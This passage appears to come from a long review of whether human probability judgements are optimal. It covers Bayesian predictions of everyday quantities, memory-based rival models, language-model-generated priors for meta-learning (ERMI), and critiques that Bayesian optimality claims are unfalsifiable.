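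This alternative seems natural for the pharaoh question, because the question gives a date and asks about the pharaoh who was ruling then, and a long reign covers more dates than a short one. On this reading, the best guess for a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years is about 21 years, compared with 17.5 under the original assumption and about 23 under the students' apparent prior. Part of the students' error may therefore come from the baseline. But applying the same correction to films would imply that the students' answers there were much too low.

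The best guess also depends on how errors are penalised. It is the median if the penalty is proportional to the size of the error, and the mean if the penalty rises with the square of the error. For the $40 million film, the mean is about $96 million because of the small chance of a blockbuster. The question did not specify which penalty applied.

The contrast between films and life spans is more certain than the exact figures. Under any of these assumptions, the best guess for a film's total takings is a multiple of what it has taken so far, while the best guess for a man's life span hardly changes until he is fairly old.

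### Crowds or individuals?

Each student answered only one version of each question, so the match with the baseline was at the level of group medians. In 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that such a match could arise even if each person knew very little. In their model, called MinK, a person remembers a few cases, perhaps only two, ignores any that fall below the amount in the question, and gives the smallest of the rest as the answer. If none is left, the person answers with the amount in the question plus a fixed percentage.

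Suppose a woman remembers a grandfather who died at 68 and an aunt who died at 84. She will predict 68 for a man of 39 and 84 for a man of 70, and she will have to guess for a man of 90. Her answers jump as the man's age increases, which a sensible forecast would not do. But other people remember different relatives, so the median of everyone's answers changes smoothly with the man's age. With two remembered cases per person, the model reproduced the original medians slightly more precisely than the Bayesian model had. However, Mozer and his colleagues could adjust the percentage to fit the data, which gave their model an advantage. No single value worked for every quantity, and they suggested a separate one for life spans.

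Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested the two models by asking each person about the same quantity many times. Their 35 participants made 20 predictions for each of eight quantities, with the questions mixed together. After the first question about a quantity, the computer chose each new amount at random between zero and the person's previous answer. For example, someone who predicted that a 39-year-old man would live to 80 might next be asked about a 52-year-old or a 7-year-old.

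The two models predict very different results. A person who remembers only deaths at 68 and 84 will eventually be asked about someone younger than 68 and will answer 68. The next age will then also be below 68, so every later answer will also be 68. If a Bayesian instead answers by drawing a total at random from the posterior, the procedure alternates between drawing a total given the amount and drawing an amount given the total. Griffiths and Kalish had proved that the distribution of answers then converges to the person's prior, whatever the first question was.

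Lewandowsky and colleagues analysed six of the quantities. For the last ten predictions in each series, they calculated a slope, which is how much a person's answer rose for each extra unit in the question. A slope of zero means the person gave the same answer whatever the amount in the question. The last column of the table gives the slope of the best guess under Griffiths and Tenenbaum's assumptions.

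| Quantity | Average slope | People with a slope of zero or less, out of 35 | Slope of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings | 0.86 | 1 | about 1.5 |
| Poem lengths | 0.65 | 3 | above 1 |
| Reigns of pharaohs | 0.82 | 3 | 1 |
| Baking times | 0.22 | 5 | irregular |
| Life spans | 0.22 | 9 | near 0, then rising |
| Film running times | 0.13 | 16 | near 0, then rising |

Most people did not settle on one answer, so these results count heavily against MinK. The many flat slopes for running times don't favour MinK over the Bayesian model, because a Bayesian's answers would also be nearly flat until the film had been running for about as long as most films last. The Bayesian model also fitted the overall spread of answers better for four of the six quantities, while MinK fitted slightly better for poems and life spans.

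But the evidence against MinK does not show that people's answers were optimal. Lewandowsky and colleagues tested whether the slopes differed from zero, not whether they equalled the Bayesian slopes. For films, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average slope ran from 0.71 to 1.02, well below the Bayesian value of 1.5. For poems it ran from 0.49 to 0.81, though any power law requires a slope above 1. People seem to have known that larger amounts imply larger totals, but they raised their predictions too little. For running times and cakes, the spread of their answers also differed noticeably from the spread in the records.

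A person with the right prior is less accurate on average if they answer with a random draw from the posterior than if they answer with its median. For a pharaoh's reign, the median is wrong by 6.5 years on average and a random draw by 9.3. The median of many people's random draws will still be close to the best guess, so a group can look optimal even if its members' individual answers are not. Vul and Pashler reported in 2008 that the average of one person's two guesses at the same fact is more accurate than either guess, as one would expect if each guess is partly a random draw.

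Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the prior separately from the way people choose an answer, so a different prior combined with a different way of answering might produce the same results. Their findings are also consistent with a less extreme version of Mozer's idea, in which people remember many cases but consult only a few each time. *Predicting the Future as Bayesian Inference* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2011) reports further evidence that people combine prior knowledge with what they observe, and rules out some simple heuristics. People could produce these results without doing the integration in their heads.

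### What public records leave out

Collecting more records does not solve the reference class problem that arose with German cities, because even a large set may be the wrong one. The prior for film takings came from 5,302 films, but the prior for running times came from 233 recent hits. The baking times came from a recipe website, where each cake counts once however many people make it. A friend's favourite line probably comes from a well-known poem, which may be longer or shorter than the average poem on a website.

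Tauber and Steyvers (2013), in *Inferring Subjective Prior Knowledge*, tried to estimate people's priors from their answers instead of from records. They asked 25 undergraduates 40 questions each and used a statistical model to select a bell curve, an Erlang distribution or a power law for each quantity. The estimated priors had much the same shapes as the distributions in the records, but those for life spans, film running times and pharaohs' reigns were somewhat too high.

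One of their questions, for which there could be no records, asked how long a man would live if the year were 2075 and medicine had advanced significantly. The students' answers implied a bell curve like the one for present-day lifespans, but with an average of 105 years. People can evidently make orderly predictions about things they have never observed by adapting what they know about something similar, though nobody can yet tell whether these predictions are accurate.

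Estimated priors also depend on the method and the people. For time on hold, Tauber and Steyvers found an Erlang distribution where Griffiths and Tenenbaum had found a power law. A caller whose beliefs follow the Erlang distribution expects the same remaining wait however long they have already waited, while one whose beliefs follow the power law expects a longer remaining wait the longer they have waited. Tauber and Steyvers could not tell whether the discrepancy came from differences between the two groups of students or between the statistical methods. They also pooled the answers of all 25 students, so an estimated prior may not describe any one of them.

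Public records don't cover most of what people predict in daily life, such as how long a quarrel between friends will last or whether a colleague will deliver a report on the promised day. The quantities in these studies are also single numbers that most people have encountered many times, and the questions give only one clue. A doctor's diagnosis or a manager's choice between two applicants depends on many clues, so a researcher would need to know how often those clues occur together. Some researchers now use language models to generate frequencies that no one has measured.

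## Everyday task statistics generated by language models

Griffiths and Tenenbaum could build a prior for film takings because records existed of what thousands of films had earned. Nobody keeps such records of the relationships people learn about in daily life, such as how watering affects tomatoes or how the length of an email affects the chance of a reply. To work out what someone should conclude about such a relationship from a few cases, a researcher needs to know how often one thing rises steadily with another, and how often it falls, levels off or goes up and down. In a 2015 model of how people learn these relationships, Christopher Lucas and his colleagues assumed that most are straight lines, but wrote that it was "not realistic" to measure how common each kind is.

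Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, tried to fill this gap with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Text often mentions which things go together, so such a model may be able to produce thousands of realistic problems.

### From a prompt to an optimal learner

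The researchers used Claude 2, a language model Anthropic released in 2023. They asked it for pairs of variables, such as calorie intake and weight, and then for 20 pairs of values for each, such as 2,300 calories with a weight of 152, and 1,850 with 143. This gave about 10,000 problems about predicting one number from another. With similar prompts they collected thousands of problems about sorting things into two categories, such as healthy and unhealthy food, and about choosing between two options.

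The next step was meta-learning, which means training a system on many problems so that it becomes better at learning new ones. A neural network received the cases in each problem one at a time. It predicted each answer from the earlier cases and then received the correct one. Its penalty was

penalty = −log(probability given to the correct answer)

and the training procedure adjusted the network to make the total penalty as small as possible.

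A network that minimises this penalty approximates Bayes-optimal learning for the collection of problems. Suppose that 80 per cent of the problems have a rising relationship and 20 per cent a falling one, and that the first few cases are twice as likely if the relationship is falling. The posterior odds of a rising relationship are then 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1. Two-thirds of the training problems that begin this way therefore have a rising relationship, so the network does best if its predictions give that possibility a weight of two-thirds. The prior comes from the mix of training problems and doesn't have to be stated separately.

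After training the network, the researchers fixed its settings and ran it through classic psychology experiments. It could still learn during an experiment because it used all the earlier cases. They call this approach ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI). For comparison, they trained similar networks on artificial problems drawn from hand-made priors.

### How realistic were the problems?

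About 75 per cent of the generated relationships between two numbers were linear, 12 per cent exponential, 7 per cent quadratic and 6 per cent periodic. Most of the linear ones were rising. Jagadish and colleagues compared these problems with 60 real data sets and the category problems with 28 others. They concluded that both sets of generated problems were realistic.

For categories, the match was looser than this suggests. The table gives figures from an earlier study by the same group, *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024). The last row measures how concentrated the useful information is in a few features. It would be zero if every feature were equally useful.

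| Property of the category problems | Hand-made | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a simple statistical model | almost 100% | about 75% | about 75% |
| Average correlation between features | 0 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Concentration of information | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The generated problems were as hard to predict as the real ones, but on the other two measures they were only about halfway between the hand-made and real problems. The real data sets are not a sample of daily life either, since they cover things that someone wanted to predict and had the data to predict.

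### Curves and categories

ERMI reproduced several known findings about how people learn relationships between numbers. Like people, it learned rising lines better than falling ones and had more trouble with cycles than with other patterns. A stricter test used drawings by 177 people, who had looked at scatter plots and sketched the curve they thought lay behind the points. When the points filled the plot, ERMI's mean squared error in predicting the drawings was 0.017, compared with 0.026 for a network with a hand-made prior. When people had to extend the curve beyond the points, the error was 0.022 for ERMI and 0.042 for the other network. The researchers had not fitted either network to people's answers.

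The hand-made prior, taken from Lucas and his colleagues, was a weak baseline, though. Almost 99 per cent of its problems were straight lines, whereas the scatter plots came from linear, quadratic and cubic functions. A network trained on so few curves was likely to do badly on them. A more varied set of artificial problems might have done as well as those generated by the language model.

For category learning, Jagadish and colleagues used a 1961 experiment in which people learn to divide eight shapes into two groups. In Type 1 problems, a single feature such as colour decides the group. In Type 2, a combination of two features decides it, so black triangles might belong with white squares. Types 3 to 5 have a rule with exceptions, and in Type 6 people must memorise every shape. The table gives average error rates. The human figures come from a 1994 repetition of the experiment.

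| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 | Type 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 20.5% |
| ERMI | 5.9% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| Hand-made prior | 6.9% | 40.9% | 24.0% | 14.3% | 28.8% | 42.0% |

ERMI's results were much closer to people's than those of the network with the hand-made prior, which had trained only on categories that a straight boundary can separate. No straight boundary separates the categories in Type 2. But Jagadish and colleagues are wrong to write that ERMI's order of difficulty was the same as people's, because Type 2 was clearly easier than Types 3 to 5 for people but not for ERMI.

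The researchers also compared how well different models predicted each person's choices, using posterior model frequency, which estimates the share of people whose choices a given model explains best. For 96 adults who did the first four types, ERMI scored 0.43 and a rational model that Anderson published in 1991 scored 0.41. Each figure had a standard error of 0.05, so neither model was clearly better. The researchers add that they may have overrated Anderson's model, because they did not penalise it for parameters taken from an earlier study. In another experiment, with 60 people, ERMI led by 0.32 to 0.24.

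In a further test, people learned to sort nine drawings of rockets into two groups, A and B, and then sorted seven rockets they had not seen before. ERMI usually chose the same group as people for six of the seven. It chose each group about equally often for the remaining rocket, which most people put in group B.

### Two aliens

ERMI's clearest lead was in choices between two options. The data came from *Heuristics from bounded meta learned inference* (2022), in which Marcel Binz and his colleagues asked 27 people to guess which of two aliens would win a sports contest. Each alien had two or four numerical attributes with no stated meaning, and participants had ten rounds with feedback to learn which attributes mattered. ERMI's posterior model frequency was 0.73 with two attributes and 0.63 with four. The competing models included a rule that uses only one attribute, a rule that weights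 all attributes equally, and a network trained on problems from the procedure that generated the aliens.

This last rival matters most for how to score people, because it approximates the normative answer for the experiment. People's choices were closer to the optimal choices for the generated everyday problems than to that answer. This may be because a high number in the experiment was as likely to harm an alien's chances as to help them, whereas 79 per cent of the attributes in the generated problems rose with the quantity to be predicted. Someone with everyday expectations would assume that bigger numbers are better and so lose some early rounds. Jagadish and colleagues did not test this explanation.

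The comparison also left out the model that Binz and his colleagues had proposed for these data, a network with limited computing resources. ERMI might have led less clearly if this strong competitor had been included.

### The world or what people write about it

Jagadish and colleagues claim that adaptation to everyday statistics is "sufficient to account for much of human cognition". This is slightly weaker than claiming that people are adapted to their environment, but it still assumes that the generated problems reflect the world. The problems might instead reflect how people think. If writers mention rising relationships more often because these are easier to think about, a language model will generate too many of them. A network trained on these problems would then resemble people even if rising and falling relationships were equally common in the world.

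Jagadish and colleagues reply that they asked Claude 2 for actual values, not for people's guesses. They add that ERMI predicts people's behaviour better than Claude 2 does when it is tested on the experiments directly, so ERMI does more than copy Claude 2's answers. But a human bias could still affect which problems Claude 2 generates. They accept something close to this, writing that the training data may already reflect the limits of human thinking because people wrote the text.

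Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, found signs that another language model, GPT-4, reflects real-world statistics in some cases and human judgement in others. They used the same method as Lewandowsky and colleagues, in which each prediction determines the next question. People overestimate the reigns of pharaohs, and GPT-4's predictions were closer to the truth than people's. For coins, GPT-4's prior put most of the probability on coins that nearly always land heads or nearly always land tails. People show a similar pattern when they judge proportions, but real coins land heads about half the time. Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's priors with people's by eye, because the human data were available only as graphs.

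Researchers could separate the two explanations using cases like the pharaohs, in which records and popular belief disagree. They could train one network on the records and another on what people believe, then see which predicts people better. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend contrasts of this general kind, because a match with behaviour does not by itself show what produced the behaviour. ERMI's comparisons with hand-made priors are a first step towards such contrasts. The category-learning comparison included a second artificial set, with curved boundaries, which predicted people no better than the first. This suggests that variety alone is not enough.

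### Whose everyday life?

Even if the generated problems describe the world accurately, they may not be the problems people face. Claude 2 often produced problems about crop yields, musical genres and types of car. A problem about rainfall and crops gets the same weight as one about practice and skill, though few people now have to predict a harvest. The prompts also presented the request as coming from a psychologist planning an experiment and specified that the answers should be predictable, though much of daily life is less predictable.

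The statistics also depend on which language model generates them. Jagadish and colleagues tried GPT-4 and rejected it because its category problems followed simple rules and resembled the hand-made ones. This was reasonable, but it meant that the researchers had to choose between two models' different pictures of the everyday environment. In their 2024 study they also warned that the data generated by Claude 2 leaned towards the United States and other Western countries. Other models' data can be unrepresentative too. According to *Privasis* (2026), a large set of invented personal records contained too few East Asian and Latin American people, among others.

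Language models can also be wrong about how common things are. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested them on ten sets of US statistics about subjects such as health, work and crime. A score of 0 meant no better than guessing, and 100 meant statistically indistinguishable from the real figures. When asked for probabilities, the best models averaged 41 for groups defined by one characteristic, such as age, and 33 for groups defined by several. When the researchers inferred the probabilities from answers about individual people, which is closer to how Jagadish and colleagues used Claude 2, the best averages were 22 and 17. On a selection of the harder questions, giving the national average for every group would have scored 46.

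Newer models may do better, but ERMI's tasks came from Claude 2, which is older than the models in this test. A better defence of ERMI is that it depends more on how variables are related than on exact rates. A model can give the wrong rate of diabetes and still correctly report that the risk rises with weight.

The accuracy of generated statistics seems to vary from one question to the next. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), generated survey responses for Colorado and Mississippi matched the real figures for sex almost perfectly and those for age and exercise closely, but included far too few people who had private health insurance or were uninsured. *Social Physics* (2026) adds that language models tend to produce homogeneous outputs, which would make a generated environment less varied than the real one. Researchers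 who use such an environment as a baseline therefore need to check it against real data, which are scarcest for the tasks where a language model would be most useful.

### Fast learners and limited minds

ERMI also learns faster than people do. In the 1961 task, it stopped improving after four blocks of 16 trials, while people continued to improve on most types of problem. In the rocket task, it reached its final pattern of answers after two blocks, while people needed 16 or more. A learner optimal for everyday problems would have done better than people did, so adaptation to the environment cannot fully explain their performance.

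Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference Explains Human Category Learning*, responded by limiting the network's computing capacity, the second blade of Simon's scissors. The limited version predicted people's choices better than eight other models in two experiments, and more closely matched how fast they learned and which problems they found hard. The limit makes the model more realistic, but it also gives researchers another assumption to adjust until the model fits.

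Models with quite different assumptions can fit some of the same results. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan et al., 2026) uses a rational model based on information theory to explain the results of three classic categorization experiments, one of which ERMI also reproduces. The model matched or outperformed several older models, including Anderson's.

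## Whether any behaviour can be called optimal

Bayesian models of behaviour contain many adjustable assumptions besides computing limits. If researchers may choose the prior, the likelihood and the payoff after seeing the data, they can make almost any response optimal. They could then use an ecological explanation to excuse every error, which would tell us nothing about whether people reason well.

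### A prior for every answer

Recall the warning light that comes on in 80 per cent of cars with a failing fuel pump and in 20 per cent of cars with a sound one. A driver sees the light and puts the chance of a failing pump at 0.60. An experimenter who assumes that failing and sound pumps are equally common expects 0.80 and records an error. But one can also work backwards from the driver's answer:

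prior odds = odds in the answer ÷ likelihood ratio = 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375

These odds correspond to a probability of 0.27. If the driver thought beforehand that 27 per cent of pumps were failing, 0.60 is exactly the Bayesian answer. The same calculation can find a prior that would justify any answer short of complete certainty.

| Driver's answer | Prior that makes it Bayesian |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 |
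| 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 |

An action that seems wrong can also be optimal given certain payoffs. Someone who believes the pump has an 80 per cent chance of failing and drives on anyway is acting optimally if a needless trip to the garage would cost more than four times as much as a breakdown.

A researcher who can choose the driver's prior will find it harder to justify two answers than one. A prior of 0.27 fits the driver's answer of 0.60 when the light comes on, but the driver should then put the chance of a failing pump at 0.09 when the light stays off. If the driver says 0.40 instead, no single prior fits both answers. The researcher can still fit them by also changing the likelihoods, on the assumption that the driver distrusts the light. A driver who starts at 0.50, and thinks the light comes on in 60 per cent of cars with failing pumps and 40 per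 cent of cars with sound ones, would give exactly these two answers.

*Is everyone Bayes?* (2011) sketches a proof that all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality unless one limits the prior, the likelihood and the payoff. In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev and Denison (2018) cite a related result, the complete class theorem, which says that some prior will make a given way of deciding optimal. Strictly, the theorem covers only ways of deciding that no alternative beats in every possible situation. If a driver worries less when a warning light comes on than when it stays off, one has to change the likelihood as well as the prior to call that behaviour optimal.

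### Just-so stories

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, argue that researchers have used this freedom in practice. They call the results "just-so stories", like Kipling's tales of how the leopard got his spots. One example is a 2002 explanation by Yair Weiss and his colleagues of why things seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, as cars do in fog. They proposed that people expect most things to move slowly, and rely more on this prior when they cannot see well. The team had no direct evidence for the prior, and added an adjustable function for contrast to improve the fit. When other researchers found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast, two defenders of the theory wrote that a different prior could fit that result too.

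Researchers can also choose payoffs that make a behaviour optimal. Football goalkeepers save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. In 2009 Michael Bar-Eli and his colleagues suggested that goalkeepers also want to avoid the feeling of conceding a goal without having tried. This is plausible, but if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, by counting saves as the only payoff.

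Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that critics have confused models with frameworks. Experiments can refute a particular Bayesian model but not the Bayesian approach, just as no single experiment could refute the germ theory of disease. They argue that other kinds of psychological model have as many adjustable parts, and that Bayesian modellers at least have to state theirs openly. They also say that modellers rarely aim to show that people are optimal, and more often compare behaviour with an optimal solution to learn what problem people are trying to solve.

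Bowers and Davis reply that they never thought Bayesian models were more flexible than others. They worry that a good fit is weak evidence for a model's prior, because a different prior and likelihood might fit equally well. A model that isn't optimal at all might also fit. For example, some researchers have explained probability matching as a search for patterns, but a simple learning network also produces it. Bowers and Davis want more comparisons with serious rival models, and they dismiss MinK, the memory model that Lewandowsky and colleagues tested, as a straw man. This seems harsh, because MinK had matched people's median predictions well.

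The reply by Griffiths and colleagues is a good defence of Bayesian modelling as a way of doing research. It is less useful for overturning a normative answer, which does require claiming that the subject's response was the best one. Griffiths and colleagues accept that such a claim requires strong constraints on the model. Frank (2013), himself a Bayesian modeller, acknowledges that many researchers find claims of optimality unfalsifiable, because modellers rarely specify the problem and the assumptions independently.

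A year before this exchange, Matt Jones and Bradley Love had made a similar criticism of what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, which they describe in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011) as neglecting the mechanisms of the mind. They prefer "Bayesian Enlightenment", which combines rational analysis with mechanisms. Studying mechanisms can restrict a researcher's choices, because a person cannot use a prior they have no way to learn or store.

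In *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011), Chater, Goodman and colleagues reply that Bayesian Fundamentalism does not exist, and that modellers study algorithms and the brain and rigorously compare models. Bowers and Davis point out that Anderson's rational analysis was an approach of this kind. The critics' worry also applies beyond Bayesians. *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011) describes a general tendency to call human judgements rational once the data are known, and advocates of ecological rationality can do this with simple heuristics as easily as Bayesians can with priors.

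### Towers and balance beams

In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* (2013), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis suspect that researchers also tend to report the tasks that people do well. In one study, people judged whether a tower of blocks on a screen would fall. A model in which people apply Newton's laws correctly but slightly misperceive the blocks' positions predicted their answers well.

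Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams, which involve the same physics. It predicted that people would get a wide range of these problems right, but children and many adults often make mistakes, such as counting the weights on each side and ignoring their distance from the pivot. Marcus and Davis list similar pairs of successes and failures in eight areas of psychology, including memory and word learning.

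They also criticise the choice of models. In a study by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, people had to describe a blue circle shown with a blue square and a green square. Participants divided $100 between "blue" and "circle" according to how likely they would be to use each word. Frank and Goodman assumed that people choose words in proportion to how specific they are. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so "circle" should get two-thirds of the money, which matches the 67 per cent in the data. But a speaker who wants to be understood should always say "circle", so the rule that fitted the data was not optimal. The instruction to divide the money may also have discouraged people from putting it all on one word.

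Even when researchers have measured the priors, the optimal answer still depends on their other assumptions. Marcus and Davis object that Griffiths and Tenenbaum ignored the timing of film takings. Films earn most of their money early, so a film now in cinemas has usually made most of its total already. Allowing for this would lower the best guess of the total, whereas assuming that people hear more about successful films would raise it.

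Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) replied to these criticisms in *Relevant and Robust*, but Marcus and Davis were not reassured. Rahnev and Denison cite Goodman, Frank and colleagues among the leading Bayesians who say they do not aim to demonstrate optimality. Griffiths and colleagues had already accused Bowers and Davis of drawing general conclusions from carefully selected examples. A similar objection applies to the list of paired tasks, because Marcus and Davis looked for failures to set beside the successes. The list shows that success on one task may not carry over to a similar one, but not how often people succeed.

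### Priors that people can see

A researcher cannot easily invent a prior if the subject can see it on the screen. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, told 24 people to imagine that a hundred dots were children standing in a line. On each trial, a randomly chosen child threw a ball straight ahead, and the subject had to work out who threw it from where it landed. Longer throws were less accurate. The pattern of dots was the prior, the ball's landing point was the evidence, and both stayed on the screen until the subject answered.

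When the dots follow a bell curve, the best guess lies between the middle of the line and the point opposite the ball. The fraction of the way to move towards the ball is

weight = *s*² / (*s*² + *c*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the children's positions and *c* is that of the throwing errors. If *s* is 10 per cent of the screen's width, the weight should be 0.74 for the short throws, which had a *c* of 6 per cent, and 0.34 for the long throws, which had a *c* of 14 per cent.

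The subjects gave more weight to short throws than to long ones, and more weight to the ball when the children were more spread out. Both adjustments were in the right direction, but the weights were not optimal. Acerbi and colleagues scored each guess by dividing its chance of being right by that of the best possible guess. The average score was 0.87. It was 0.89 both for people who saw bell curves throughout and for people who saw bell curves in training and then patterns that mostly had two clusters.

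A score of 0.87 makes the subjects' performance look better than it was, because they rarely did better than they could have by using only the dots or only the ball. The equal scores for bell curves and clusters are more informative, because people in earlier experiments had needed thousands of trials to learn a prior with two peaks, if they learned it at all. Acerbi and colleagues conclude that such a prior is harder to learn than to use. People who fail in an environment with a complicated pattern may therefore have the wrong prior rather than be unable to reason with the right one.

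The subjects were shown the prior, but this did not completely determine what they believed. In the model that fitted best, they misjudged the spread of the dots and the accuracy of the throws, made decisions that varied at random, and occasionally lost concentration. These errors explain the subjects' guesses without making them optimal.

Rahnev and Denison reviewed a much larger set of experiments on perception and found departures from the optimum in nearly every kind of task. For example, suppose one of two faint patterns appears three times as often as the other. To be right as often as possible, an observer should report the rarer one only when the evidence favours it by more than three to one. In most studies, people adjust in this direction but not far enough, even when researchers tell them the probabilities before each trial. They usually adjust even less well to unequal payoffs.

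One explanation is that further adjustment brings little reward. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an observer who is right 69 per cent of the time when ignoring the base rate could reach 78 per cent by using it perfectly. But half the ideal adjustment achieves 76 per cent, and the observer would need many trials to notice the remaining two-point difference.

Group averages can hide these errors. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged which way a striped pattern was tilted. Each person did four sessions on different days, and 57 of the 68 sessions showed a significant bias towards one answer. People tended to keep the same bias from day to day. In studies of this kind, the average across people is usually close to optimal because individual biases cancel out.

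Rahnev and Denison's review collects failures, so it cannot show how often people fall short. They argue that neither "people are optimal" nor "people are suboptimal" means anything until one has specified the assumptions. For example, if one judges only the final decision and lets observers choose everything else, a person who shuts her eyes and guesses counts as optimal, because guessing is the best she can do without evidence.

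### Adding the cost of thinking

The person with her eyes shut has at least saved some effort, and many psychologists think that effort belongs in the baseline. They call a strategy resource-rational if it gives the best balance between its expected payoff and its costs in time, attention and computation:

value of a strategy = expected payoff − cost of using it

Suppose people earn 10 cents for each correct answer, and are right 80 per cent of the time if they glance at a picture and 90 per cent of the time if they study it. Studying it earns one extra cent on average, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding the extra effort is worth less than a cent to them. If nobody measures this value, a researcher can say that it was more than a cent for everyone who glanced and less for everyone who studied. The researcher can then choose the value freely, like the driver's prior of 0.27.

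Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025), in *Beyond Suboptimality*, tested resource rationality without measuring the mental resources a decision uses. They started from a 2020 experiment by Jiwon Yeon and Dobromir Rahnev, in which people briefly saw an array of circles in four colours and had to choose the most common colour, either from all four or from just two. In the best-fitting model, people remembered only the colour that seemed most common. Someone who wrongly thought this was green, and then had to choose between white and red, could only guess.

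Lee and colleagues point out that the most common colour was always one of the options, so people had little reason to remember the others. They ran three experiments, each with 30 students who saw 49 circles for half a second. They added trials in which the most common colour was not an option. By the third experiment, half the trials were choices between the two rarest colours, on which someone who remembered only the two most common colours would do no better than chance.

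The table shows how much worse each of three models fits than the best model, which scores zero. A difference of less than 3 is too small to favour either model. The first two rows come from the part of each experiment with the added trials, and cover only choices between two colours that included the most common colour. The last row covers choices that did not include the most common colour.

| Experiment | Circles of each colour | Remembers one colour | Remembers two | Remembers all four |
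|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16, 11, 11, 11 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Second | 20, 17, 9, 3 | 7.6 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Third | 23, 19, 6, 1 | 72.8 | 27.6 | 0 |

People evidently can retain information about all four colours when they need it, so the earlier result does not prove that the mind keeps only one. The design also addresses the worry about free choices well. However much effort attention takes, people should attend more closely when doing so becomes more useful, and an experiment can show if they don't.

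The progression from one colour to four is less clear than it looks, however. No model clearly won in the first experiment, and the researchers changed the colours as well as the questions. With six circles of one colour and one of another, even the rarest colours were easy to tell apart. Lee and colleagues also suggest that people may have been more willing to pay attention because the experiment was shorter. They did not test this, and critics object to such untested explanations.

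Resource rationality lets researchers choose the cost freely unless they measure it or predict how behaviour will change. Rahnev and Denison note that people may also want to save energy or avoid boredom, and that a complete list of costs would have to cover our entire evolutionary history. Nobody can specify such a list, so appealing to one could justify calling any behaviour optimal.

### How to test an ecological explanation

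Researchers can make an ecological explanation testable by fixing some of their choices before they see the answers. For the driver who said 0.60, they could count how many of the cars that such drivers encounter have failing pumps. If the figure is about 27 per cent, the explanation passes the test. If it is 5 per cent, the answer should have been 0.17 and the explanation is wrong. They could also ask drivers what they believed beforehand, as Fang and colleagues did with bidders. That would show whether the driver reasoned consistently, but only the count can show whether the prior matches how often pumps fail.

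The prior should also predict people's answers in other tasks. A driver who believes that 27 per cent of pumps are failing should answer 0.09 when the light is off, and should consider odds of 8 to 3 fair for a bet that a car's pump is failing. If researchers need a new prior for every question, the priors just restate the answers. People may have good reason to use different priors for different things, since a car usually moves faster than a leaf in the wind. But researchers then have to decide in advance which things should share a prior, which is the reference class problem again.

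Both sides in the dispute agree that a model should predict new data. Such a test is most informative when rival explanations predict different results, as they often do when the environment changes. Suppose the driver takes a job at a garage where half the cars have failing pumps. The driver's answer of 0.60 should rise towards 0.80 as the driver learns the new base rate if it came from a prior of 0.27, but stay at 0.60 if it came from a prior of 0.50 and distrust of the light.

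Some explanations have passed a test like this. People's errors in judging dots shifted when Tong and colleagues changed which proportions were common, and people choosing shapes trusted a default more when Forsgren and colleagues made it more reliable. Other results are mixed. In many perceptual tasks, people tend to repeat their previous answer, perhaps because ordinary surroundings usually change little from one moment to the next. According to Rahnev and Denison, people adjust when an experimenter changes how each trial depends on the last, but they do so strongly only in the direction of their existing bias. A lifelong habit may be slow to change, but unless researchers say beforehand how slow, they can count both change and its absence as support for their explanation.

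Another option is to keep the Bayesian model and drop the claim that people are optimal, as Sean Tauber and his colleagues proposed in 2017. In their descriptive approach, the prior is a hypothesis about what someone believes, which researchers estimate from the data and compare with other hypotheses. The driver's 0.27 could then correctly describe a false belief. Rahnev and Denison recommend something similar for perception. They want researchers to test every part of a model with equal care and to treat whether the decision rule is optimal as irrelevant.

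With this approach, researchers are no longer tempted to adjust a prior until people look rational, but they also give up the ecological defence. Even if a prior estimated from the driver's answers explains why the driver said 0.60, it cannot show that an experimenter was wrong to score that answer as an error.

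## Errors that persist, and what they cost outside the laboratory

In 1981 Daniel Kahneman joked that critics defended experimental subjects as a lawyer defends a client, by pleading "temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment, or judicial mistakes". Some of the critics' objections have proved right, most clearly those about how researchers chose general-knowledge questions. But other errors remain after researchers have fixed the experiment, and at least one occurs among experienced professionals at work.

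### Errors that outlast the objections

In their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky argued that a better format usually reduces a bias without removing it. The urn experiment and the bet on Linda both fit this description.

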